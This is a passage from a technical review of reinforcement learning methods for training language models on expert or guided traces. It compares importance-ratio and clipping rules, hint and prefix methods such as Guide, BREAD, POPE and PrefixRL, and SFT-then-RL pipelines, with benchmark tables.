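*Step-GUI Technical Report* uses the same kind of rule to train agents that operate graphical interfaces, and its training setup is closer to using outside guidance. When every attempt at a task fails, the trainer adds hints from the correct solution to the prompt and the policy tries again. The policy still writes the text, but with hints it will not have later. The Step-GUI team describes the clipping rule as one of several improvements and gives no separate result for it.

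### One ratio for the whole trace

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from a 2025 paper of the same name, drops token-level clipping and computes a single ratio for the trace:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

The weight s is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it does not shrink toward zero as the trace gets longer, as the plain product does. *HISPO* (2026) gives every token in the trace this weight and applies clipping to the trace as a whole.

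GSPO clips based on s, the geometric mean of a trace's token probability ratios, so one rare token has little effect on whether the trace is clipped. GSPO's clipping band is typically orders of magnitude narrower than GRPO's, so suppose it extends 0.001 to either side of 1. In a trace of 4,000 tokens, a single token's probability could rise from 0.001 to about 0.054 before it alone pushed s over the limit. Token-level clipping with an upper limit of 1.2 would have stopped the rise at 0.0012.

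The drawback is that all the tokens in a trace now share one limit. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that once s leaves the band, every token loses its gradient, including those whose probabilities have hardly changed. This is especially likely with an expert trace, because it contains many unlikely tokens whose probabilities tend to rise together. With the old policy as the denominator, a 4,000-token trace would reach its limit if 200 of its tokens became about 2% more likely. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO often needs tight limits to stay stable, which can slow learning.

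With a denominator of 1, GSPO's ratio s would be the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities for the expert's tokens. If that mean were 0.7, the token with probability 0.001 would get a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.001, because the mean includes the high probabilities of the ordinary words around it. This would remove the shrinkage and avoid the clipping problem, since s could not exceed 1. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, as GSPO was designed for rollouts from the old policy.

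*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without GSPO's importance weight s, keeping the clip in both runs. The learning curves mostly overlapped, and the paper concludes that the clip matters and s probably does not. But a clip this tight keeps s very close to 1 for most rollouts that still have a gradient, so removing s changes little. The finding would not carry over to expert traces when the denominator of s is set to 1.

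### No ratio on successes

Some researchers who object to clipping also reject the importance ratio. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that if a token from a successful rollout has become less likely since the old policy generated it, the ratio reduces its weight when it should be reinforced more. Tokens from successful rollouts that have become more likely get more weight, which makes them even more likely. An unlikely expert token with a denominator of 1 is an extreme case of the same problem.

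Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, treat successes and failures by different rules. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises them:

- for a successful trace, the weight is 1, whoever wrote it
- for a failed trace, the weight is the ratio of the whole trace, limited to values between 0 and 1

For a successful expert trace, the push on each token is A × (1 − p), or 0.87 for the token with probability 0.001, and no limit stops it. Hou and colleagues use the same push to teach a model new facts. For a failed trace, the weight shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to write it, so training stops pushing down text that the policy no longer writes. A failed expert trace gets almost no weight from the start, but this does little harm because the policy would not have written it.

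This rule suits expert traces better than the others because it does not assume that the text comes from a recent copy of the policy. Le Roux and colleagues report that it can learn from a fixed collection of stored traces and stays stable without a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Their main aim, however, is to use sampled attempts that other methods waste, especially failed ones. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about traces from a much stronger teacher, where the first updates are much more likely to fall on tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. All the objections to full-strength SFT on such tokens apply here too, except that the advantage shrinks as the policy improves.

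The following table compares the rules for an expert token that starts at a probability of 0.001 in a trace with an advantage of 0.875. It uses a cap of 1.2 for CISPO and a mean probability of 0.7 for GSPO with a denominator of 1.

| Rule | Push with the old policy as denominator, once p reaches 0.002 | Push with a denominator of 1, at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | 0 | 0.0009 |
| DAPO | 0 | 0.0009 |
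| CISPO | 1.05 | 0.0009 |
| Scaled gradient, β₁ = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.0009 |
| GSPO | 0.87, or 0 once the trace leaves the band | 0.61 |
| Tapered REINFORCE | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first four rules give the same result when the denominator is 1, as in LUFFY, so the choice among them matters only with a different denominator.

### Removing the clip in a mixed run

The best-known experiment on clipping in mixed-policy training did not concern the expert's tokens at all. Yan and colleagues never clipped the expert trace in LUFFY. They found that clipping affected LUFFY's own rollouts more often than those of a purely on-policy run, and they then removed it there as well:

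| Training | With the clip on rollouts | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Mixed, with policy shaping | 47.8 | 50.1 |

Removing the clip raised scores by 2.3 points when expert traces were used, with gains on all six benchmarks. It lowered scores by 0.6 points without expert traces, with declines on four of the six.

Yan and colleagues explain that clipping can suppress learning from the expert traces. Since those traces had no clip, the effect must be indirect. LUFFY makes two updates per batch, each on half of the problems. Training on the expert traces in the first half changes the policy, which changes the ratios of the rollouts in the second half. If one of those rollouts succeeds and contains a step the expert also uses, such as re-checking a result, the first update may already have made that step more likely. The clip would then prevent the second update from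 reinforcing it. This would explain why the change helped only when expert traces were used, but nobody has checked which tokens the clip removed.

The result is suggestive, but each score comes from a single training run, so a difference of two or three points could partly be chance. Yan and colleagues removed both sides of the clip, so the gain may have come from failed rollouts. They also did not test the change in mixed training without policy shaping. Zhong and colleagues kept the clip on rollouts in their mixed-policy method and still scored slightly higher than their rerun of LUFFY, so a mixed run can do well with the clip.

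The medical experiments by Chen and colleagues give more direct evidence about expert tokens because they clip those tokens. Restoring ordinary clipping against the old policy reduced their method's performance far more than clipping reduced LUFFY's, although this result comes from one method in one field.

### What clipping protects against

Clipping exists to keep training stable, and loosening it can do harm. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared clipping rules on tasks in which a model acts over many turns: household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and mathematics with software tools. They first trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen models on successful examples for the first three tasks, and tuned each method's settings separately. Besides CISPO, they tested SAPO, which replaces the hard clip with a weight that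 fades smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1.

| Rule | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | AIME, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4 | 57.7 | 83.9 | 50.0 |
| CISPO | 54.4 | 54.7 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| SAPO | 25.2 | 52.1 | 30.3 | 45.0 |
| GSPO | 78.6 | 72.5 | 82.2 | 51.3 |

Across all measures, GRPO averaged 46.2, CISPO 34.0, SAPO 32.2 and GSPO 52.3. These averages mix success rates with task scores on other scales, so the separate success rates are more informative. The damage from loose clipping ranged from slight in WebShop to severe in Sokoban.

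On ALFWorld, CISPO and SAPO learned faster than GRPO at first, so an experiment that ended at step 100 would have favoured their looser clipping rules. Around step 130, both collapsed. Their gradients exploded, and the policies moved far from their starting points and stopped writing actions in a valid format.

Wang and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to failed attempts that the policy had already made less likely. The formula for the push helps explain why these are dangerous. It includes the factor 1 − p, which shrinks as a successful token becomes more likely, so the push fades. On a failed token, the factor grows toward 1 as the token becomes less likely, so only a shrinking weight or a clip can stop the downward push. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that such updates spread the token's lost probability over many irrelevant tokens. Similarly,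 *DAPO* left its lower limit at 0.2 because widening it would let training drive some tokens' probabilities to zero.

A targeted fix supports this diagnosis. Wang and colleagues discarded failed sequences whose tokens had become much less likely on average, and otherwise kept the loose rules. On ALFWorld, CISPO's success rate rose from 54.4% to 78.9% and SAPO's from 25.2% to 76.9%, both well above GRPO. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model lowered CISPO's result to 38.5%, and larger update batches lowered it to 21.6%. The loose upper limit evidently did not cause the training collapse, because the repaired versions still had it.

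Other teams loosened the clip without trouble. Su and colleagues saw stable gradients with Clip-Higher, CISPO and GPPO, even though GPPO keeps lowering the probability of tokens from failed attempts with a constant weight. Their policy answered mathematics problems in a single response, where one badly formatted action cannot ruin the rest of the attempt. However, MiniMax used CISPO to train M2 as an agent, so multi-turn tasks alone do not make CISPO fail.

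The versions of CISPO may also differ. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the weight on a failed token has a lower bound just below 1, while MiniMax used no lower bound or set it to zero. If the bound was active in Wang and colleagues' runs, the downward push on failed tokens would not have faded as it did in MiniMax's. This can only be part of the explanation, because SAPO's weight does fade and SAPO collapsed too.

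Wang and colleagues also found that training on older data worsened results. When they raised the number of policy updates per batch of rollouts from the lowest setting to the highest, success on ALFWorld fell from 60.8% to 52.7%, and the share of AIME problems solved within 32 attempts fell from 87.3% to 75.0%. Expert traces are much further from the policy than any of those rollouts, so a method that is stable on slightly old rollouts may not be stable on expert text. LUFFY ran for 860 steps without clipping and did not collapse, but it made only two updates per batch, so its rollouts were never very old.

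For mixed-policy training, these results favour loosening the upper limit and keeping the lower one. Trainers usually discard expert traces with wrong answers, so nearly all the expert's tokens come from successful traces, where the push fades by itself. The collapse in *ARLArena* was caused by the policy's own failed rollouts, and the lower limit can stay in place for those. Yan and colleagues removed both limits at once, so it is unclear whether LUFFY would have gained as much, or more, from removing only the upper one.

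## The case for guidance the model could have written itself

Some researchers change the expert's text or its context instead of the weights or the clipping rule. If the policy gives the expert's wording a probability near zero, they rewrite the text in words the policy could plausibly have produced, or they put help in the prompt and let the policy write the solution. The importance ratios should then stay moderate, with less need for a special weight.

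This view rests on the observation that a policy can often use help it would never have produced. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with traces from stronger models. Its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, fell from 36.9% to between 24.7% and 28.8%, depending on the teacher. But the same model solved more mathematics problems when given the opening of an expert solution, and longer openings helped more.

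### How Guide changes the ratio

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Guide. The policy first attempts each problem without help. If every attempt fails, it makes the same number of new attempts with a hint in the prompt. GPT-4o writes the hints from a human solution, moving from general principles to more specific advice without giving the calculations. The policy still has to write the whole solution.

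The aim is for the policy to succeed without the hint, so the trainer removes the hint when computing the current probability:

r = π(yₜ | problem, earlier tokens) ÷ π_old(yₜ | problem, hint, earlier tokens)

The behaviour policy is therefore the old policy given a hint. The trainer can compute this policy's probabilities exactly, so it doesn't have to guess a teacher's. The two models also use the same tokenizer, because they are copies of one model.

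Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 with the hint and 0.2 without it. The ratio is 0.33, and the push on the logit is 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.27, times the advantage, which is a sizeable update. But if the hint reveals the decisive step, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.001. The ratio is 0.0011, the same as for a teacher who gave the token a probability of 0.9. Guide keeps the ratios moderate for steps the policy can work out for itself, but updates still shrink when only the hint supplies the step.

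Nath and colleagues also reshape the ratio, using a variation on LUFFY. They multiply each token's weight by 1/(P₉₀ + r), where P₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the ratios in that trace. If this factor multiplies the ratio inside the objective, the result is LUFFY's function with P₉₀ in place of 0.1. When P₉₀ = 1, this function leaves the gradient of a very unlikely token nearly unchanged and cuts the gradient of a token with a ratio of 1 to a quarter. Early tests of the reshaping showed modest gains, so some of Guide's advantage may come from this factor rather than the hints.

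### Guide's results

Nath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 94,000 problems and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average success rate for a single attempt and for the best of 16:

| Training | One attempt | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 58.1 |
| SFT on human solutions | 40.4 | 53.8 |
| GRPO | 49.3 | 67.1 |
| Guide, hints after total failure | 51.0 | 70.2 |
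| Guide, hints always | 41.0 | 60.0 |

Guide's lead over GRPO on single attempts is 1.7 points. A third of it comes from AIME 2024, where the difference is about one problem out of 30. With the context length doubled to 8,000 tokens, the lead shrank to 0.3 points (49.6 against 49.3), although Guide's best-of-16 average was still 3.7 points higher. The lead was larger with a 32-billion-parameter model (56.3 against 52.9), but more than half of it came from AIME 2024.

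Giving hints all the time was far worse than giving none. This is surprising because the importance ratio is supposed to turn hinted attempts into training for the problem without a hint. Part of the explanation may be that token-level ratios don't correct for the probability of the preceding text, which the policy might never produce without the hint.

### Why training diverged with clipping

Guide's training diverged after about 50 steps with ordinary clipping but was stable without it. Nath and colleagues explain that hinted attempts have small importance ratios, and that the clip inflates these ratios and makes the updates unstable.

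The objective printed in the paper does not behave this way. It keeps PPO's minimum, so clipping can remove gradients but can't enlarge them. As with expert traces and a denominator of 1, a token with a small ratio keeps its small gradient in a successful attempt and gets none in a failed one.

The explanation would fit a different objective, in which the trainer clips the ratio first and then uses it as a fixed weight on the gradient of the log-probability. A ratio of 0.01 would become 0.8, and the policy would receive nearly the full SFT gradient on every unlikely token. The code may have worked this way, or the divergence may have had another cause. Clipping does create an imbalance in failed attempts, because training stops discouraging the tokens that depended on the hint but continues to discourage the rest.

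Another unstable version, which used the old policy's probability without the hint as the denominator, supports the idea that large pushes were the problem. Every ratio in that version starts at 1, even for tokens that the policy would almost never write unaided. Dong and colleagues also got their worst result when they used the old policy as the denominator for expert traces.

### What the theory predicts

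Nath and colleagues offer a theorem that Guide learns faster than GRPO. Let s be the policy's success rate on a problem without the hint, k the number of attempts, and Ā the average advantage of the hinted attempts, which the theorem assumes to be positive. For a small step, the extra improvement on that problem is proportional to

(1 − s)ᵏ × Ā × s

The factor (1 − s)ᵏ is the probability that all unaided attempts fail and the hint is used. The final s comes from the derivative of the success rate, which is small when successes are rare. With eight attempts, the product without Ā is 0.043 at a success rate of 10%, 0.009 at 1% and 0.001 at 0.1%. It peaks at a success rate of one in nine and is zero for a problem that the policy never solves.

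The predicted gain therefore disappears where the model most needs help. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the unaided success rate must be above zero. When it is zero, the average reward is flat, which limits any exact correction, and a hint does not change this.

The proof also relies on a lemma that the gradient of a trace's log-probability with the hint equals the importance ratio times the gradient without the hint. These are gradients of the network's output for two different inputs, and they generally point in different directions. Importance sampling corrects an average over many samples and does not make the two gradients parallel. The proof then omits the ratio from the update, so it describes stronger training than Guide performs. Restoring the ratio would usually make the predicted gain even smaller.

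A second lemma is meant to explain why hints should be given only after every attempt has failed. In its formulas, however, hints always add a term to the improvement, and that term is positive whenever hinted attempts still do better than average. The formulas therefore favour constant hints, contrary to both the lemma's conclusion and the experimental result. They omit the effect seen in the experiment, where constant hints meant that the policy no longer made attempts without them, so the case for Guide has to rest on its scores.

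### Rewriting the expert's trace

A trainer can also keep the expert's solution and change its wording, instead of asking the policy for a new solution. In *Reason in the Words You Speak*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) do this for models that answer questions about videos, using a method they call Echo-GRPO. In one example, the teacher's "school of fish" becomes "several fish" in the rewritten trace.

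Before training starts, the policy's initial version rewrites the teacher's traces. For each new token, the trainer computes this version's next-token probabilities twice, once with the teacher's trace and an instruction to rewrite it, and once with only the question. It keeps the five most likely candidates from the first calculation, multiplies the two probabilities for each, and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.6 with the trace and 0.01 without it, and another has 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.006 and 0.06, so between these two, the second is chosen about 91% of the time, although the first is closer to the teacher's text.

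The rewritten trace then replaces one of six rollouts in the group. The importance ratio's denominator is the old policy's probability for both the rewritten traces and the unaltered teacher traces in the comparison runs. With this denominator, every ratio starts at 1, however unlikely the token is. But Lee and colleagues attribute clipping to the teacher's tokens being unlikely under the policy, which they say pushes the ratio outside the clipping range.

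Rewriting guidance into text the model could have written makes its tokens' importance ratios less likely to reach the clipping limit, because the same change in a logit moves the ratio less when the token already has a high probability. The trainer splits each batch into four updates and uses each trace in only one of them, so earlier updates can push an unlikely token's ratio past the limit before the trainer uses its trace.

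Lee and colleagues measured the share of training samples with at least one clipped token. In a run with about 9,000 questions, the average was 26.1% with the teacher's own traces, 7.9% with rewritten traces and 7.8% for GRPO without a teacher. These figures make clipping look more common than it is, because one clipped token is enough to count a whole sample. The researchers also found that 71.8% of the clipped tokens in the teacher-trace run were important to the meaning, such as nouns from the question, compared with 67.5% after rewriting. They do not give the share of such words among all tokens.

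The timing raises a further doubt, because clipping may have been a symptom of training that was already going wrong. During the first 200 steps, when the teacher's wording should be least familiar, the three runs had almost the same amount of clipping. Clipping in the teacher-trace run then rose to 44.6% between steps 300 and 400. Only one trace in six came from the teacher, so if each sample is a single trace, most of the affected samples must have been the policy's own rollouts.

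### What rewriting achieved

Lee and colleagues tested three models on five video benchmarks, after training on 2,400 questions:

| Training | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 50.7 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 58.2 | 50.9 |
| GRPO with the teacher's trace | 39.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with the rewritten trace | 57.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 |

Rewriting turned a harmful trace into a harmless or slightly useful one. The rewritten traces beat plain GRPO, which needs no teacher, by 1.3 points on one model and 1.8 on another, but gave no gain on the largest. In a smaller test on text mathematics, their advantage was larger, at 41.1 against 33.3. That test used three competition sets with one answer per problem, so the difference is probably about seven problems out of 90.

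To find out how much of the damage came from clipping, the researchers restored the gradient for selected tokens of the original traces. On three of the benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 35.9 with ordinary clipping. Restoring important words raised this to 52.0, and restoring the same number of random tokens raised it to 48.4. This is good evidence that it matters which tokens the clip removes. But restoring all tokens gave only 40.8, and even the best version scored below GRPO without a teacher, which reached 56.0. Clipping accounts for part of the damage, and learning from the teacher's wording at full strength seems to cause some too.

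Rewriting also helped when the model trained on the traces without clipping. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from the traces by SFT before GRPO, rewriting them raised the five-benchmark average from 54.0 to 57.8, slightly above Echo-GRPO's. Adding rewritten traces to LUFFY raised its average by only 0.3 points. The benefit therefore probably comes from text that is easier for the policy to learn, whatever the training objective, and the effect on clipping is only part of it.

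### Continuing from part of a solution

Prefix methods give the policy the beginning of a correct solution and let it write the rest. If the old and current policies are both conditioned on the prefix, the continuation is an ordinary on-policy rollout for an easier problem. The continuation's importance ratios correctly start at 1, because the old policy generated those tokens in that context.

The trainer still has to decide whether to include the prefix in the loss. Including it teaches the policy to write the expert's opening, but brings back the problem of weighting unlikely tokens. If the prefix is left out, every expert token has an effective weight of zero. The policy learns only to finish a solution that the expert started, so any improvement at solving the whole problem has to come from parameters that both tasks share.

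Prefix-RFT, a 2025 method by Huang, Cheng and colleagues, includes the expert's text in the loss. *Reuse your FLOPs* groups it with methods that train the model to imitate expert data when correct rollouts are rare. The three methods below leave the prefix out of the loss.

Starting the policy partway through a solution makes it more likely to succeed. If a solution has ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts from the beginning, but once in four if it starts after the eighth step. Once it can finish reliably from there, it can start from an earlier step.

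BREAD, a method from Zhang, Huang and colleagues, automatically looks for a suitable starting point. When all attempts at a problem fail, it splits the expert trace into ten parts and tries the first half as a prefix. It lengthens the prefix if every new attempt fails and shortens it if every one succeeds. On NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 64.7% with BREAD, compared with 53.7% for SFT followed by GRPO and 47.5% for GRPO alone. On the easier MATH dataset, BREAD scored about the same as SFT followed by GRPO (84.3% and 84.6%).

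Qu and colleagues first tried raising the upper clipping limit on problems that their policy almost never solved. Entropy rose, but the policy did not solve noticeably more of them. Their method, POPE, instead uses prefixes of human solutions. It picks the shortest prefix, from a few evenly spaced ones, that lets the untrained model succeed at least once. Half of the training problems have a prefix.

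They applied this to problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Without any prefix at test time, the POPE model solved 15.5% of these training problems in one attempt, against 13.6% for plain RL. With 16 attempts, the figures were 42.5% and 32.9%. SFT on the same human solutions reached only 2.0% in one attempt. The human solutions helped as context but had almost no value as training targets, although a terse human solution is also an unusually poor template for a long reasoning trace.

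PrefixRL comes closest to using guidance the model could have written, because the prefixes in its main experiments come from the model's own traces. *Reuse your FLOPs*, which introduces the method, samples a version of Llama-3.1-8B until it produces one correct trace for each of 1,000 hard problems, then cuts three prefixes from each trace. The model's success rate on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Even counting the compute used to find those traces, PrefixRL needed half the compute of SFT followed by RL to reach the same training reward. Prefixes from a Qwen model worked about as well.

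*Reuse your FLOPs* also proves that any policy that is best on the combined set of problems with and without prefixes is best on those without. The proof assumes that the prefixes come from correct solutions and that some policy of the same type could produce all of them. Under these assumptions, the two goals don't conflict at the optimum, but training with prefixes still isn't guaranteed to improve the policy on problems without them.

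### Gentler hints and guidance at single tokens

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *HINT* to prefixes that contain part of the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with such prefixes whenever all its attempts failed. The training reward rose quickly, but accuracy on the MATH-500 test stalled. In their method, a stronger model instead supplies a general idea, such as a type of proof. They report average improvements of 9.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.8% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

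They also propose a measure of how well guidance suits a policy, called affinity:

affinity = E × exp(−U ÷ τ)

E is the share of updates, weighted by the size of the advantage, whose log ratios stay within a distance δ of zero. U is the standard deviation of those log ratios, and τ is δ/2. If E is 0.9 and U equals τ, affinity is about 0.33. A policy that does not change has an affinity of 1, so the measure can be used to detect unstable training but not to determine whether the policy is learning anything.

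HINT is also unclear about whether its ratio is conditioned on the hint. The formula includes the hint in both the numerator and the denominator, which would train the policy to use hints, as in BREAD. But the accompanying text says that the policy update uses only the original problem, which is closer to Guide.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, bring in the expert one token at a time. Their method, MENTOR, samples each token from a blend of the two models:

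π_mix = (1 − w) × π + w × π_expert, with w = min(1, H ÷ γ)

H is the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, and γ is a threshold set from the entropies in the batch. The expert therefore has the most influence where the policy's entropy is high. If w is 0.5, a token with probabilities of 0.001 under the policy and 0.9 under the expert appears about 45% of the time. The ratio in the formula divides by the old policy's probability, not the blend's, so this token would start with nearly the full push. Guided attempts can't receive a negative advantage, so failed ones have no effect.

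MENTOR outperformed plain RL on the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, but the expert has almost no influence when the policy is confident and wrong, because the policy's entropy is then low. If the policy puts 99.9% of the probability on one wrong token and 0.1% on the right one, its entropy H is about 0.008. If γ is 1, the expert raises the right token's probability from 0.1% to less than 1%.

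The methods differ most in what they compare and what they train on:

| Method | Ratio in the update | Text in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | policy without the hint ÷ old policy with it | the policy's hinted attempt |
| Echo-GRPO | policy ÷ old policy, neither with the teacher's trace | the rewritten trace |
| BREAD and POPE | policy ÷ old policy, both with the prefix | the policy's continuation |
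| PrefixRL | none, since it updates directly on fresh rollouts | the policy's continuation |
| MENTOR | policy ÷ old policy, neither with the expert | a trace sampled from the blend |

### What familiar wording can lose

The main objection is that making a trace more likely may remove the reason for using it. Echo-GRPO multiplies a token's probability with the teacher's trace in view by its probability without the trace, so a token needs some probability without the trace to remain likely. Chen and colleagues used an invented drug, AHA-Medicine, to test whether a policy could learn something wholly new. The policy might give that name a probability of 0.99 with the trace in view, but perhaps 0.00000001 without it. An ordinary drug name with probabilities of 0.005 and 0.1 would have a product 50,000 times as large, so the rewritten trace would read naturally but teach the policy the wrong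 drug.

One of Lee and colleagues' own tests points to the same risk. When they kept the ten most likely candidates for each token instead of five, the policy's habits had more influence on the wording, and the average on three benchmarks fell from 58.2 to 53.4. They attribute the drop to drift away from the teacher's meaning. Keeping only one candidate gave an average of 57.0. Most of the benefit therefore comes from letting the policy restate the trace, and pushing the wording further toward what the policy would have written soon lowers scores.

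This may not matter much for most mathematics, because a solution can depend on an unusual choice of method even when every sentence in it is ordinary, and rewriting can preserve the method. The danger is greatest when the new content is a rare word, name or symbol.

### Whether help carries over to the bare problem

Another objection to hints and prefixes is that a policy may learn to succeed only with help. *Reuse your FLOPs* provides the best evidence against this. In some runs, it trained a policy only on prefixed problems and then tested it without prefixes. Success rose first at the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally on problems with no prefix. When the training prefixes were very long, success without prefixes took much longer to improve, but the improvement was measurable after 800 steps.

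Zhang, Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a smaller model. After training with 40% of each expert trace in the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also did better without any of the trace. They built a harder test from 500 problems that a model had failed in three attempts even after SFT. Training on 400 of them with BREAD steadily improved performance on the other 100, while GRPO and SFT led to little improvement.

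A reasoning model often restates what it has been given, checks it and goes back over earlier steps. In doing so, it writes some of the expert's ideas in its own words, and those words are included in the loss. Qu and colleagues tested whether this helps the model apply what it learns with the prefix to problems without it. When they told the model not to repeat or refer to the prefix, it solved more problems with the prefix but fewer without it. Because only the instruction changed, this is fairly strong evidence that restating the prefix is part of how the transfer happens.

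Guidance also has to be related to what the policy would do without it. In another experiment in *Reuse your FLOPs*, the policy practised one hard problem with a second problem and its solution in the prompt. When both problems needed the same strategy, the policy reached 63% on the problem it practised (best of four attempts) and 60% on the one in the prompt, which it had never practised solving. Practising the first problem by itself gave 18%. An unrelated problem in the prompt did not bring this benefit. This comparison covers only three problems.

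Too much help can prevent the transfer. An earlier version of the POPE paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, warns that a prefix that makes a problem very easy teaches little that helps without the prefix. The stalled test accuracy in Wang, Han and colleagues' experiment fits this warning, as does Guide's poor result with constant hints. But PrefixRL succeeded with prefixed problems alone, which suggests that constant help does not always prevent transfer. The model almost never solved PrefixRL's problems without a prefix, whereas the policy could already solve many of Guide's unaided.

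The policy may not learn the expert's approach. On one hard problem, more than half of the prefixes in PrefixRL mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the policy used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. During training, both with and without the prefix, the policy dropped the theorem and adopted another approach that had initially appeared in fewer than 2% of continuations. This is an advantage when the goal is a correct answer, but a method that gives the expert's tokens no weight does not guarantee that the policy will learn a particular behaviour.

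Qu and colleagues expect guidance to fall short when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. They suggest that training on the solution itself may then be necessary, but leave open how to do this without memorisation or unstable training.

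## The case for supervised training first, reinforcement afterwards

Ratios and clipping cause trouble because the RL update includes text that the policy would rarely write. Using that text only in a separate supervised stage avoids the problem. When the policy gives an expert token a probability of 0.001, SFT raises the token's logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.999, and no ratio or clip reduces it. Once the policy has learned the expert's way of solving problems, ordinary RL can refine that approach on the policy's own rollouts, where the ratios stay near 1.

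SFT also teaches the model the expert's mannerisms and disturbs some of its existing habits, so training with SFT first relies on the later RL to remove whatever doesn't help. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SRFT* that the order matters. RL after SFT raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 47.3 to 52.5, while SFT after RL lowered it from 49.4 to 37.4.

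Mixing still did better in the early comparisons. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, SFT followed by RL averaged 48.2 in mathematics and 44.8 on other subjects, against 50.1 and 57.8 for LUFFY. LUFFY also used 59% as much GPU time, mainly because the SFT model wrote very long solutions, which took more compute to generate during RL.

### Switching between the two losses

Some teams kept the full-strength SFT loss but moved it into the RL run. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps with SFT alone and, separately, with RL alone. They then tracked 1,000 problems, sorted by how often the original model had solved them in eight attempts. RL did better on problems the model had solved at least three times, and SFT did better on those it had never solved. SFT also made the model fail some problems it could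 solve before.

ReLIFT runs ordinary RL and sets aside each problem on which every rollout fails, along with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 or another expert. When it has collected enough of these for a batch, it takes one SFT step on them and goes back to RL. The published run used 8,640 of the 46,000 available expert traces, which saves a lot of work if people have to write them.

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, choose between SFT and reinforcement learning for each problem. Their method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), samples eight rollouts and computes the share that are correct. If the share is above a threshold γ, the trainer applies GRPO to the rollouts; otherwise it applies SFT to the expert trace. For Qwen models they set γ to 0, so the trainer uses SFT only when all eight rollouts fail.

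They describe both losses with one formula:

gradient = mask × (1 ÷ π_ref) × A × ∇π

The mask is 0 where clipping removes a token and 1 elsewhere. The denominator π_ref depends on the method. It is the old policy's probability in PPO, 1 in plain mixing, and the current policy's probability in SFT.

The single objective that Lv and colleagues say SFT and RL share is the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrations. Those two terms can push the parameters in opposite directions, so sharing an objective does not establish their conclusion that SFT and RL do not conflict.

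Their ablation is more useful. They kept the switch and changed only the loss on expert traces, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model:

| Loss on the expert trace | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 41.9 |
| LUFFY's off-policy RL loss | 38.1 |
| Both, with SFT at a tenth of the strength | 40.3 |

This is close to a direct test of full weight against a shaped ratio, and full weight did better. However, the test used only one small model, and the SFT loss is also larger overall, so the result may partly reflect the total weight given to the expert data.

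HPT's result also has to be reconciled with the poor result Yan and colleagues got when they added an SFT loss on every problem. The likely explanation is that HPT uses SFT only on problems where the policy fails every attempt. Raising the threshold, so that SFT also replaced RL on problems with one success in eight attempts, lowered HPT's average from 41.9 to 38.7. Full-strength imitation seems to help on problems where the policy has no successes to learn from, and to do harm on others.

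SRFT (Fu and colleagues) applies an SFT loss and a LUFFY-style RL loss to the expert traces throughout training, alongside RL on the policy's own rollouts, rather than switching from SFT to RL. The coefficient on the SFT loss is 0.5 × exp(−H), where H is the policy's entropy, so the SFT loss has less influence when the policy is uncertain. At an entropy of 0.5 the coefficient is 0.30, so a token with probability 0.001 gets a push of 0.30 from the SFT loss and almost nothing from the RL loss, whose importance ratio has a denominator of 1. Fixing the coefficient at 1 lowered the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 59.1 to 55.1.

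Fu and colleagues also argue against separate stages. After a long SFT stage of 350 steps, scores dipped when RL began. RL then moved the model's output probabilities back towards those of the base model. They interpret this as a sign that SFT had moved the model too far. Someone who favours separate stages could argue that RL was working as intended, by discarding the parts of the expert's style that earn no reward.

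### Two bugs in the supervised baselines

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the published advantage of mixed methods over SFT followed by RL to two software bugs that made the SFT models worse.

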